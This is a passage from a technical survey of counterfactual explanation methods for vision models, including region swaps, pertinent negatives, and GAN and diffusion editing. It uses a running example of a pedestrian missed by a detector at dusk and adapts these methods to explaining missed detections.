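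To explain a miss, one would reverse the deletion search and look for the smallest region whose replacement raises the "person" score. The search might then produce fewer stray marks, since Chang and colleagues believe that it is harder to raise one chosen class than to lower it. But the generator paints whatever is likely given the rest of the picture, and the rest of this picture is a street at dusk. It will paint more dusk, so the method can't test the light. If the mask covers the parked car, the generator may paint the missing shins, or it may paint bare road and leave a person who ends at the knee. The two variants test different things, and someone has to look at them to know which one the detector received. (Diffusion models, which can follow a written instruction about what to paint, give more control.)

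### Copying in part of another picture

The replacement content can come from another photograph. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with a query image and a "distractor" image that the classifier assigns to the foil class. They look for the smallest set of regions in the query that they can replace with regions from the distractor to make the classifier choose the foil class.

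The replacement takes place inside the network. Its first part, f, turns a picture into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes what the network found there. For a bird classifier the grid was 7 by 7, with 512 numbers per cell. The edited grid is

f(I\*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

where I is the query, I′ the distractor, a marks the cells to replace, and P rearranges the distractor's cells so that any of them can go anywhere. With 49 cells in each picture, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible single replacements. The program tries every one, keeps the replacement that most raises the foil class, and repeats until the label changes. On 200 species of bird this took 7.4 replacements on average for a randomly chosen foil species and 5.3 for a similar-looking one.

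The choice of foil affected which part of the bird was identified as important. The most important cell in the query was the same 78% of the time when the foil pictures showed the same species, but only 42% of the time when they showed different species.

Goyal and colleagues also explain a few misclassifications. In one, the classifier mistook a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red spot on the wing was hard to see. The program compared the picture with a distractor, another picture of a red-winged blackbird, and copied over the red spot. For the dusk pedestrian, the distractor could be the neighbour in the pale coat, who scored 0.71. Copying the cells that show the coat might raise the pedestrian's score more than copying those that show the legs, because the two people stand the same way behind the same car.

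There are two obstacles. First, a 7-by-7 grid on the usual 224-by-224 input has cells 32 pixels wide, so a pedestrian 50 pixels tall would occupy about two of them, and a useful search would need a finer grid. Second, the classifier's new label comes from the edited grid, and nobody can judge whether a camera could record such a grid. Goyal and colleagues paste pixels together only to illustrate the result, so an engineer who wants a variant in the sense used so far has to paste the pixels, blend the edges and run the detector from the start.

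The search may also replace a wing with a head if that raises the foil class the most. To prevent this, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Making Heads or Tails*, add a second network, trained without labels, that gives similar descriptions to similar parts. If u is the description of a query cell and u′ that of a distractor cell, the likelihood that they show the same part is

L = exp(u · u′ ÷ τ) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all distractor cells)

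with τ = 0.1. The program then chooses the replacement with the highest log(probability of the foil class) + 0.4 × log L.

In an invented example, the program may replace the missed pedestrian's lower leg with the neighbour's lower leg, thigh or head. The products u · u′ are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, which give likelihoods of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0008. The lower leg would bring the foil's probability to 0.40, and the head would bring it to 0.55. The program would choose the head over the lower leg on probability alone, but with the matching term the lower leg scores −0.97 and the head −3.45, so it picks the lower leg.

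Vandenhende and colleagues also let the program draw on several distractor images, after discarding the 90% of cell pairs that match worst. On the bird pictures, the share of replacements that replaced a body part with the same body part rose from 8.3% with Goyal and colleagues' method to 35.3%, and the average number of replacements fell from 5.5 to 3.9. The extra images account for this fall, because the matching term alone had increased the number to 6.8 by ruling out some effective but senseless replacements. About two in three replacements for birds, and five in six for dogs, still didn't match by the body-part measure.

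### When the answer was "nothing there"

Covering parts of a picture can show what a positive detection depended on, but the detector missed the dusk pedestrian. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* defines two kinds of explanation that help show why this is a problem. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when a fixed value, typically black, covers all the others. A complete explanation is also necessary, meaning that covering only those pixels in the original picture changes the label.

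Under the first definition, the smallest sufficient set of pixels for the miss is empty, because the classifier detects no pedestrian in a completely black photograph either. This supports the doubts raised in the paper about masking when a classifier has found nothing. The second definition is still of some use. If covering the shop window raises the pedestrian's score to 0.50, the window is a complete explanation of the miss. Masking can therefore reveal something that interferes with detection, but it can't add light or make a shin visible.

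Additions are the subject of Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*. They borrow the term "pertinent negative" from medicine and criminology, where it means a factor whose absence is necessary for the conclusion. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. The absence of sputum and chills points to flu, so sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives. In a picture, a pertinent negative is the smallest addition δ that would change the label:

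minimise c · lead + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The lead is how far the original label scores above the highest-scoring other label after the addition. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to a few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It rebuilds images like those it was trained on well, so a large error in the last term suggests that the addition has made the picture implausible.

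The pictures were handwritten digits, which a classifier labelled with 99.4% accuracy. Adding a short horizontal line at the top of a "3" changed its label to "5", and adding a line to a "4" changed its label to "9". Using the autoencoder made the added strokes thicker and easier to read. Every pertinent negative (an addition found by the search) changed the label, but this is weak evidence for the explanations, because the search accepts an addition only once another label scores higher than the original.

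The idea suits a miss, because it means looking for what would have to be there for the detector to find the person. But it is hard to decide what counts as an addition. In an image of a digit, black means that nothing is there, so, as *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) notes, adding to the image just means putting white on black. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as "nothing". In the dusk scene this would probably be the dark grey of the road, so a dark coat would count as almost nothing and a white road marking as a lot. The hidden shins don't fit the scheme either, because showing them means removing part of the car.

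Pertinent negatives are easier to interpret when the input is a list of named conditions. Dhurandhar and colleagues also used them to explain a network that rated the risk of invoices from features such as whether the supplier appeared in a company register. Experts who reviewed 45 invoices accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives.

### Borrowing pixel values from positive images

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* has its own way of making additions, and one of its illustrations is a brain scan in which the classifier missed a real tumour. The method needs no generator:

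1. Collect scans that the classifier labels "tumour", and find a sufficient or complete explanation for each one in advance.
2. Find the collected scan closest to the query scan, and list the pixel values in its explanation.
3. Mark a small rectangle in the query scan, at the place where the explanation lay or at one that a clinician picks.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier again.
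5. If the label hasn't changed, take larger steps, and then use a larger rectangle. Stop when the label changes or the image has moved too far from the original.

The researchers tried this on 560 brain images and 277 images of skin lesions, all with a negative label. For the brain images, the version with complete explanations changed the label in 85% of cases while staying within 0.25 of the original on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. For the skin lesions, it changed the label in 67% of cases, within a looser limit of 0.48.

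One of the generators used for comparison also changed most labels on the brain images, but each result was farther from its original, in pixel distance, than 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset are from each other. The results also looked much alike, as if the generator had learned to produce one picture that gets the desired label. On skin lesions, the generators and a crude cut-and-paste method succeeded more often than the new method when the limit on distance was loose enough.

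The comparison reflects a general objection that using a generator explains one black box with another. When a generated variant changes the label, the reason may lie in the classifier, in the generator's learned model of a normal image or in a flaw in the search. The objection applies to Chang and colleagues' in-fills, and even more to methods that generate the whole scene. It is a good reason to use a simple edit alongside a generated one. The method avoids the problem by not requiring plausible images, which the paper says an audit of a classifier doesn't need. A harmless smudge that makes the classifier report a tumour would therefore count as a finding. That's fair if the aim is to expose weaknesses, but such a smudge doesn't explain why the classifier missed a tumour that was there.

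The results on brain scans also may not carry over to street photographs. The method borrows pixel values but discards their arrangement. This may be enough in a brain scan, where a tumour can show up as a patch of different brightness. In the photograph of the pedestrian at dusk, it could make the coat paler but couldn't separate the legs. The 560 brain images also included both healthy tissue and missed tumours, so the 85% is not a success rate for misses alone.

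### Things whose presence lowers the score

A detector may also miss someone because the photograph contains something it has learned to treat as evidence that no person is there. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying mechanism an encoded absence. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept, such as a dog's snout, if adding the concept to the picture lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative connection from another neuron that responds to the concept, and some other source of activation for that connection to reduce.

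Researchers tested whether parts of an image can suppress the response of classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each channel (a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern) in the last layer before the classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In a network called VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with patches chosen because they activate the channel least. Pasting in a patch therefore explains only a small part of the drop by itself. In some of the channels they examined, the suppressing patches came from similar classes. One channel important for recognizing Border Collies responded less when the image included parts of a Leonberger, another breed of dog.

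An ordinary saliency map of a Border Collie can't show that a Leonberger's features count against "Border Collie", because there is no Leonberger in the picture. Hesse and colleagues instead calculate maps for the "Border Collie" output on pictures of other things, and look for regions with a negative effect. A similar test for the missed pedestrian starts with a person the detector finds easily. Suppose that person scores 0.90. If pasting the shop window beside them lowers the score to 0.60, while other patches of the same size lower it only to 0.87, the window probably counts against "person" in that scene. Hesse and colleagues did not test a detector, so it is not known whether shop windows or bumpers have this effect.

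Hesse and colleagues also point out that a region swap always removes something as well as adding something, so it can't show which of the two mattered. In the dusk scene, copying visible shins over the car's bumper changes two possible causes of the miss at once, the hidden shins and the edges of the car. Replacing the car with a low wall would keep the shins hidden, while moving the car behind the pedestrian would reveal them and keep the car in the scene.

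### Two causes, each sufficient

Even well-chosen edits can fail to reveal a cause when an outcome has more causes than it needs, which philosophers call overdetermination. If two people throw stones at a window and both stones hit it at the same moment, the window would still have broken if either person had not thrown. Removing one stone at a time would therefore suggest that neither broke it.

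Suppose that for the dusk pedestrian the dark coat and the hidden shins are each sufficient for a miss, given the rest of the scene. Here are invented scores from two detectors:

| Variant | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Pale coat | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Car moved behind the pedestrian, shins visible | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Both changes | 0.55 | 0.78 |

Both detectors still miss the pedestrian after either single edit. With detector A, an engineer who records the scores can see that each edit closes more than half of the gap, and will probably try them together. With detector B, changing both the coat and the shins would raise the score by 0.47, but either edit alone hardly moves it, so the engineer could easily conclude that neither matters. The coat and the shins can together count as the cause here under the definition of an actual cause that Miller takes from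 Halpern and Pearl, even though changing either one alone does not change the outcome.

Methods that build up a change one step at a time are vulnerable to this. Goyal and colleagues' program picks the best single replacement first, so with detector B it would choose a meaningless change that happened to score 0.33 over either of the real causes. Chang and colleagues' search is less vulnerable because its first masks replace about half of the pixels, so it tries many combinations of regions from the start.

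An engineer could simply test every combination. Seven suspects allow 127 combinations of changes, which is a trivial number of runs for a detector but a lot of pictures to edit convincingly. It takes less work to begin at the other end, with a variant in which all seven conditions are different and the detector finds the pedestrian. The engineer then restores the original conditions one by one, and undoes any step that causes a miss. With detector B, this might go as follows:

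| Condition restored | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (all seven changed) | 0.93 | Start |
| Dusk | 0.90 | Keep |
| Side view | 0.87 | Keep |
| Legs together | 0.84 | Keep |
| Post and shop window | 0.81 | Keep |
| Parked car, but behind the pedestrian | 0.78 | Keep |
| Dark coat | 0.31 | Undo |
| Hidden shins | 0.32 | Undo |

Eight pictures are enough to find the pair that single edits missed. Restoring the features in a different order could lead to a different answer. For example, if daylight also let the classifier detect the pedestrian, restoring the coat and the shins first would leave daylight as the explanation. The procedure also depends on being able to make the first picture, which needs new light, a new viewing angle and a new stance. Greying out regions, filling them with likely content or swapping them can't reliably produce any of these.

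## Generated street scenes in which single objects are changed

A generator can redraw the whole street, so in principle it can change dusk to noon or move the parked car back a metre. STEEX and OCTET, two methods from the Paris laboratory Valeo.ai, use generators to make such changes to real driving photographs. Both explain models that predict which manoeuvres a car may make, such as moving forward or turning left. These models don't detect pedestrians, and nobody seems to have published a similar search for a missed pedestrian, so either method would need adapting before it could be used on the dusk scene.

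### Searching through a generator

A generator G turns a list of numbers z, called the latent code, into a picture G(z). STEEX and OCTET both use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains the generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from photographs. After training, most codes should produce a believable picture of a street.

Jacob and colleagues derive their search from the objective that gave the faint adversarial pattern, a penalty for the wrong output plus a penalty for distance from the query image. They make two changes. The program may return only pictures that the generator can draw, and it measures distance between codes instead of between pixels:

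minimise over z: decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ · distance(z, z₀)

Here M is the model to be explained, y is the output the engineer wants, and z₀ is the code of the query image. For a classifier, the decision loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of y. The loss is 1.61 when that probability is 0.2 and 0.11 when it is 0.9.

The program can calculate how a small change in each number of z would affect this total, because M and G are both differentiable. It moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that improves the total, draws the new picture, runs M on it and repeats. The weights of both networks stay fixed. *Latent-CF* (2020) proposes a simple version of this method as a baseline for others. It starts from the query's code in an autoencoder and adjusts the code along the gradient until the target class reaches the desired probability.

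Measuring distance between codes instead of pixels changes which pictures count as close. In pixels, the daylight version was forty times as far from the dusk photograph as the version with the adversarial pattern was. If a few numbers in the code control the light, the daylight version's code may be close to the dusk photograph's, and there may be no code that produces the adversarial pattern.

The change can still be hard to interpret. Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that only the meaning of the change separates a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example. A latent code is another list of unlabelled numbers until someone works out what they do. STEEX and OCTET organise this list differently, so they can test different causes.

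### STEEX keeps the layout and changes the surfaces

STEEX separates where things are from what they look like:

1. A segmentation network labels every pixel of the photograph with one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree.
2. An encoder describes the appearance of each class with one code. All the cars in the picture share a code, for example.
3. The generator redraws the scene from the label map and the codes.
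4. The search adjusts the codes for 100 steps and leaves the label map alone.

Jacob and colleagues searched for changes to a street scene that would switch a model's output from "stop" to "move forward". The search turned the traffic light green and also switched off the brake lights of the car ahead. Either change alone might have been enough, so they let the user restrict the search to chosen classes of object. When only the traffic light could change, the model still switched to "move forward", even though a stopped car blocked the way. Restricting the search to buildings exposed another fault, which was that green or red gleams on the façades could also flip the output.

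The STEEX paper also tested the method on models with a known flaw. It used three classifiers that judge whether a face looks young, each trained on only the top, middle or bottom of the pictures. STEEX mainly changed the hair for the first, the wrinkles for the second, and the facial hair and neck for the third. This is good evidence that the edits depend on the classifier and not just on what the generator tends to change, but the result may not carry over to pedestrians, who fill much less of the picture than these faces do.

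STEEX cannot test position because its label map is fixed. The map assigns some pixels to the car and others to the person, so the car always hides the shins and the legs are always together. Jacob and colleagues left moving, adding and removing objects to future work. The shared codes are also a problem in the dusk scene, because if the search gives the missed pedestrian a paler coat, the neighbour's coat changes too.

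STEEX also needs the segmentation network to find the pedestrian. If that network labels a dark figure as road, the generator will paint road there, and the variant will contain no pedestrian. On face portraits, replacing the network's label maps with correct ones improved the results only slightly, but a pedestrian at dusk whom the classifier has already missed is a harder case.

### OCTET describes a scene as forty blobs

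OCTET removes the fixed layout by using BlobGAN, which generates pictures from "blobs". Zemni and colleagues adapted it to street scenes with 40 blobs. Each blob has five spatial values φ (two coordinates for its centre, a scale, an aspect ratio and a rotation angle) and a style vector ψ that describes its appearance. The generator draws the blobs as ellipses on a coarse canvas and then turns the canvas into a picture. A blob disappears if its scale is zero or negative, so the search can add or remove an object by changing one number.

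The generator learns to use the blobs from unlabelled photographs, so nobody specifies what each one represents. Zemni and colleagues trained it for 17 days on one graphics processor. To find out what each blob represented, they removed it from 200 generated scenes and counted which kinds of pixels disappeared. Six of the 40 blobs mostly produced cars. Blob 30 usually produced a car in the middle of the picture, and blob 35 usually produced one on the right.

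**The search.** OCTET minimises the same total as STEEX, with z now standing for all the spatial values and style vectors together.

**The distance.** The program compares each blob with its counterpart in the query image and adds up the differences:

distance(z, z₀) = sum over the 40 blobs of ‖φₖ − φₖ⁰‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ⁰‖₁

The double bars with a small 1 mean the sum of absolute differences, and the small zero marks the query's values. STEEX uses squared differences instead, and the choice affects how many objects move. Suppose the output would change if one car moved by 0.4 or if four cars moved by 0.1 each. With squared differences, the penalty is 0.16 for the single move and 0.04 for the four small moves together, so the search spreads the change over the whole street. With absolute differences, the penalty is 0.4 either way, so spreading the change has no advantage, and the search does best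 by making the changes that most affect the output per unit. The resulting explanations tend to change few objects.

The user can also restrict the search to style, position or particular blobs, and each restriction gives a different foil. A search over style shows how the car ahead would have had to look for the classifier's decision to change, and a search over position shows where the car would have had to be.

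**The inversion.** Before any of this can start, the program needs a code from which the generator reproduces the photograph. An encoder E, trained for the purpose, makes a first guess, and the program then improves it:

minimise over φ, ψ: LPIPS(G(φ, ψ), x) + L2(G(φ, ψ), x) + L2(f(G(φ, ψ)), f(x)) + L2((φ, ψ), E(x))

L2 is a distance based on squared differences. The first two terms make the copy look like the photograph x to a person and match it pixel by pixel. In the third term, f is the features inside the model under study, so this term favours copies that the model processes in the same way as the original. The last term keeps the code near the encoder's estimate.

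The model must give the copy the same output as the photograph. Otherwise the search would start from a scene whose output had already changed for no known reason. OCTET's copies met this requirement for 91.3% of images, compared with 73.0% without the third term and 71.5% with the encoder's guess alone.

OCTET needs 28 seconds per image. Inversion takes 85% of that, leaving about 4 seconds for the search, so trying several restrictions takes little extra time once there is a good copy. But Zemni and colleagues say that inversion is also the main source of unwanted differences between the query and the final picture. When they left out the last term, some objects disappeared from the copies, "especially grey cars that blend in the road". A pedestrian in dark clothes on a dark street could presumably disappear in the same way.

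### What the searches found in driving scenes

Zemni and colleagues trained the generator on BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 driving scenes. They explained the decisions of a DenseNet121, a common type of image classifier, trained on BDD-OIA, a 20,000-scene extension of BDD100k. For each scene, the classifier gives four yes-or-no answers about whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right, and more than one answer can be yes.

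To flip the "forward" and "stop" outputs, OCTET often changed the distance to the car in front. A version that could alter only style flipped them by changing the brake lights. For "left", the explanations suggested that the classifier relied on there being no continuous line on the road. In one scene where the classifier allowed a left turn, OCTET reversed the decision by moving the parked cars on the left closer. It moved a single yellow car to the left when that was all it could change, and painted a double line when it could change only the road.

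Some restricted searches gave unexpected results. In one photograph, the car ahead seemed to be braking, but the classifier did not output "stop". Bringing that car closer and making its brake lights stand out changed the output. So did switching on a car blob that was inactive in the original, which added another braking vehicle elsewhere in the scene. Zemni and colleagues had not expected the second result and suggest investigating the model further.

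With a suitable λ, OCTET and STEEX both flip the output for nearly every image. This is less reassuring than it sounds. A search restricted to style nearly always finds a style that works, even for outputs that also depend on position. So when STEEX succeeds by changing the brake lights, it does not follow that the distance to the car is unimportant. (OCTET's pictures also scored as more realistic than STEEX's, and people who saw them predicted a classifier's outputs better than people who did not.)

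OCTET also works on a model whose output is closer to a detector's. Zemni and colleagues applied it to DeepLabv3, a segmentation network that marks where the car can drive. They edited the network's output by hand, for example by adding or deleting a lane, and replaced the decision loss with a segmentation loss that measures the mismatch with the edited version. The resulting pictures had different road markings and vehicles in different places. The network treated a lane behind a broken white line as driveable, but not one behind a double yellow line. They showed only a few examples, but these suggest that the search can target an output at a particular place in the image, as explaining a missed pedestrian requires.

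*SAFE*, by Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, uses a saliency map to determine where the picture may change. Its generator takes the photograph, the map and the desired label, and produces the altered picture without searching through latent codes. During training, a penalty multiplies each pixel's change by one minus its saliency. Changing a pixel by 100 levels therefore incurs a penalty of 10 where the saliency is 0.9, and 90 where it is 0.1.

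The classifier was a ResNet50 that chooses between "go" and "stop". SAFE flipped its output for 93.8% of images, compared with about 56% and 55% for two general image-translation methods. In one scene, SAFE turned "stop" into "go" by fading out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turning a street sign into a green light. Selecting features is optional in STEEX and OCTET, although Samadi and colleagues argue that both methods depend on it. The scores for STEEX and OCTET come from their own papers, which used a different classifier and larger images, so SAFE's reported advantage in realism doesn't come from a direct comparison.

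This penalty could make it harder to find out why the classifier missed the pedestrian at dusk. It confines the changes to a few highlighted places, but the cause may be poor light across the whole street.

### A decision loss for a missed pedestrian

To apply OCTET's search to the dusk scene, the decision loss has to refer to one person's box. Let b be that person's true box. For the picture G(z), the detector produces candidates with boxes bᵢ and "person" scores sᵢ. The number to raise is the same score s as before, which in these terms is

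s(z) = the largest sᵢ among candidates with IoU(bᵢ, b) ≥ 0.5

and a simple loss is

decision(z) = max(0, 0.50 − s(z))

For the dusk photograph, this is 0.50 − 0.31 = 0.19. It reaches zero once the detector would keep the box, so making the pedestrian easier still to detect, with a score of 0.95, would not reduce it further. The weight λ must still be small enough. If a pale coat that closes the gap is at a distance of 2, its total is 2λ, compared with 0.19 for the unchanged scene. The search will select the coat only if λ is below 0.095.

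Other researchers have used a detector's output to steer a generator, mostly to cause failures. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, start from random noise and adjust the generation until the detector makes a mistake. They use only the five most confident detections, because a loss that combines thousands of boxes barely changes when any one of them does. That rule would probably exclude the dusk pedestrian, whose confidence score of 0.31 would rank below those of half a dozen parked cars. Selecting candidates by their overlap with b also avoids combining thousands of boxes, and it keeps the pedestrian's box.

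*AUTHENTICATION* (Zarei, Jutras and colleagues, 2025) leaves a car, truck or drone unchanged and generates new surroundings for it. It calculates how the detection loss depends on the generator's starting noise, then changes the noise to make detection worse. Only 6.58% of the generated images caused a failure. Changing the noise in the opposite direction would favour detection. Keeping a pedestrian fixed while changing the surroundings would be a good way to test the effects of the parked car and the shop window. *DASH* (2025) also includes a detector's confidence in the loss, but uses it to keep an object out of the generated image while a second model wrongly reports that object. None of these searches starts from a photograph of a missed person and looks for the smallest change that gets the person detected.

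One complication of such a search is that the true box moves if the person moves. If the search shifts the pedestrian sideways by half the width of the box, a detector's box that follows perfectly has an IoU of only 0.33 with the old true box, so the loss counts a correct detection as a miss. The engineer can freeze the spatial values of the pedestrian's blob, or move b along with the blob and have someone redraw the box in the final picture. Freezing is simpler, and it also prevents the search from succeeding just by making the pedestrian bigger.

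Moving the car can also change the true box. If annotators draw boxes around only the visible part of a person, uncovering the shins makes the box taller. If its height grows from 100 pixels to 125, its IoU with the old box is 0.80. That difference is harmless on its own, but it leaves less room for error in the detector's box.

Non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes duplicate boxes, is not differentiable because it either keeps a box or deletes it. A small change in the picture usually has no effect on the result and occasionally removes a whole box, so the program has no gradient to follow. In practice, the program can calculate the loss from the candidate boxes before suppression and then run the complete detector on the final picture. This fails when suppression caused the miss by deleting a good box that scored high enough. The loss is then already zero although the person is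 missing from the output, and the search would have to lower the score of the box that displaced the good one instead. Detectors without a suppression step, such as YOLO26, don't have this problem.

The search can also fail when two people stand close together. If the box of the neighbour in the pale coat overlaps the missed pedestrian's true box by at least 0.5, then s(z) is 0.71 from the start and the search stops immediately. The program therefore has to ignore boxes that match another person better.

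If no candidate overlaps the person enough, s(z) is undefined and the search has nothing to improve. One could replace s(z) with the largest product of IoU and score, which also increases as a box moves closer to the person. But a box with an IoU of 0.45 and a score of 0.80 has a product of 0.36, while the box in the dusk scene, with an IoU of, say, 0.60 and a score of 0.31, has a product of 0.19. The search would then work on the badly placed box, so the strict version is better when the person was missed because of a low score.

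The inversion also needs changes. A box of 40 by 100 pixels covers 1.3% of a 640 by 480 photograph, so a copy can match the photograph closely on average and still get the pedestrian wrong. The comparison should therefore give the pedestrian's box much more weight. Requiring the copy to keep the model's output is also a weaker check for a miss than for a manoeuvre, because the model's output is still a miss if the pedestrian is missing from the copy. Someone has to check that the person is still there and that the score is still near 0.31. If the copy scores 0.46, copying alone has closed most of the gap between 0.31 and 0.50, so a variant that reaches 0.50 explains very little.

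### Which suspects a generator could test

Even with a suitable loss, neither generator can vary all seven suspected causes. The following table is an inference from how they are built, since nobody has tried them on this task:

| Suspected cause | STEEX | OCTET |
|---|---|---|
| Too little light | Yes, through the codes of many classes | Yes, through the styles of many blobs |
| Dark clothing | Only for everyone in the picture at once | Yes, if the pedestrian has a separate blob |
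| Side view | No | No direct control |
| Legs together | No | No direct control |
| Hidden shins | No | Yes, by moving the car |
| Edges of the parked car | Colour only, for all cars at once | Yes, by moving or removing the car |
| Post or shop window | Appearance only | Yes, if it has a separate blob |

The condition about a separate blob may not be met. The published analysis identifies blobs for cars and roads, but it is unclear whether any blob reliably represents a pedestrian. This is doubtful for small pedestrians because OCTET draws its blobs on a coarse grid of 8 rows and 16 columns. The generated pictures are 512 pixels wide and 256 high, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A person 50 pixels tall in a photograph 720 pixels high would be only about 18 pixels tall in the generated picture, which is smaller than one cell.

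OCTET can tilt, stretch and move the elliptical blob that represents a pedestrian, but the blob has no legs, so stance and viewing direction can only be encoded in the style vector, along with the appearance of the coat. A search over that vector might return a pedestrian who is paler, faces the camera and has their legs apart, which would again leave the engineer with several changes at once.

OCTET's distance also biases the search against changes in lighting. Daylight changes the style of nearly all the blobs, while a pale coat changes only one. If either change would get the pedestrian detected, the search will tend to return the coat and leave out the lighting, even though both are equally good answers. A separate search in which all the blobs must change style together would test daylight fairly.

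Overdetermination also remains a problem, because the program picks each step based on the effect of very small changes. In the earlier example of detector B, the coat and the shins are each enough to cause a miss, so neither making the coat slightly paler nor moving the car slightly raises the score much. The search may stall or start changing some irrelevant detail. Starting it from several altered scenes, including one with both changes already made, would help.

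More recent work uses better generators but has not closed these gaps. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* also edits a scene object by object. It draws the result with a diffusion model and penalizes object descriptions that are unlike those of real images. Its tests use photographs of faces and ClevrTex, a set of artificial scenes with textured objects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edits street photographs to study how a driving model responds. A model that reads images and text proposes at most one edit per scene from a fixed list, and a diffusion editor carries it out. The list includes adding and removing a pedestrian, but not changing a pedestrian's coat or stance.

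## Edited photographs made with diffusion models

OCTET has to find a latent code for a photograph before it can edit it. This step takes most of OCTET's running time and sometimes erases grey cars. A diffusion model can start from the photograph itself. A program adds noise to the photograph, then has the model remove the noise while steering it towards a picture for which the classifier gives the other outcome. This has become the most common way to make counterfactual images. Researchers have tried it on classifiers of faces, animals, chest X-rays and driving decisions, but apparently not on a pedestrian detector.

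### Adding noise and taking it away

The noisy version of a photograph x at step t is

zₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where ε is random noise from a normal distribution. The number αₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, when almost nothing of the photograph remains. Take one pixel of the dusk pedestrian's coat, with a brightness of −0.80 on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and suppose its noise is 0.50. When αₜ is 0.81, the noisy pixel is 0.90 × (−0.80) + 0.44 × 0.50 = −0.50, which is still dark. When αₜ is 0.04, it is 0.20 × (−0.80) + 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.33, and the coat has almost no influence.

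Researchers train the model by adding known noise to many photographs and having a network learn to estimate the noise from the noisy versions. The trained network can then compute a mean μ(zₜ) and a variance Σ(zₜ) for a slightly cleaner version of any noisy picture zₜ. The program draws that cleaner picture at random from a normal distribution with this mean and variance, and repeats the step until no noise is left.

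To edit a photograph, the program adds only some of the noise. A little noise wipes out texture and fine detail but leaves the layout, while more noise lets the model redraw larger shapes. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, the first method to make counterfactual images this way, with a starting point of 60 steps out of 200. For the dusk pedestrian, a similar amount of noise might be enough to change the coat. Separating the legs would probably need more, which could also change other parts of the street.

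### Steering each step

Without steering, the model would just produce another version of the same dusk street. DiME therefore shifts the mean at every step:

zₜ₋₁ ~ N( μ(zₜ) − Σ(zₜ) · ∇L(zₜ), Σ(zₜ) )

The symbol ~ N(…) means "drawn from a normal distribution with this mean and variance". The loss L has two main parts, one that penalizes an output that differs from the target and one that penalizes visible differences from the query image. For each pixel, the gradient ∇L gives how the loss would change if that pixel became a little brighter. Suppose a pixel has a mean of 0.10, a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of −5, so brightening it would lower the loss. Its new mean is 0.10 − 0.01 × (−5) = 0.15.

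Like the search through a GAN's latent codes, this method follows a gradient from the tested model. But it applies the gradient in many small steps, and the diffusion model redraws the picture after each one. In principle, the redrawing should remove anything that doesn't look like a photograph, including the faint patterns of adversarial examples.

For a missed pedestrian, the first part of L could be the decision loss from the OCTET adaptation, max(0, 0.50 − s).

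### The tested model has never seen noise

The gradient has to come from the model under study, which learned from clean photographs, so its output and gradient mean little when the picture is full of noise. Earlier work on guided diffusion used a classifier trained on noisy pictures, but retraining the detector on noise would produce a different detector, and the engineer wants to know why the original one missed someone.

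DiME avoids this problem by producing a clean picture at every step. From each noisy picture zₜ, the program runs all the remaining denoising steps without steering, gives the clean result xₜ to the classifier, and uses the resulting gradient to steer one step from zₜ. It then discards the clean picture and repeats the process from the new noisy one. With 60 steps of noise, a single variant takes about 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at around 1,800. If the label doesn't change, DiME raises the weight on the classifier and starts over, for up to three runs in all.

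There is also an approximation in the gradient. The classifier's gradient refers to the clean picture xₜ, but the program has to change the noisy picture zₜ, and tracing the effect back through dozens of denoising steps would need too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead rearrange the noising formula. If the noise stays fixed, a small change to zₜ changes xₜ by 1/√αₜ times as much, so

∇L(zₜ) = (1 ÷ √αₜ) · ∇L(xₜ)

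This treats the long denoising process as if it exactly reversed a single addition of noise.

DiME's pictures were much more realistic than those from earlier methods. The test used CelebA celebrity portraits, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, and a classifier of smiles and youth. On FID, a measure of realism where lower is better, DiME scored 3.17 for smiles, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 29.4.

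Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid the repeated denoising. Their method, DVCE, takes the network's current estimate of the noise, ε̂, and calculates what the clean picture would be if that estimate were right:

x̂ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) ÷ √αₜ

This is fast, but the estimate gets worse as the noise increases. If the network estimates the coat pixel's noise as 0.40 when it is really 0.50, the formula gives −0.75 with αₜ at 0.81, close to the true −0.80. With αₜ at 0.04, the same error gives −0.31, so the black coat comes out as mid-grey.

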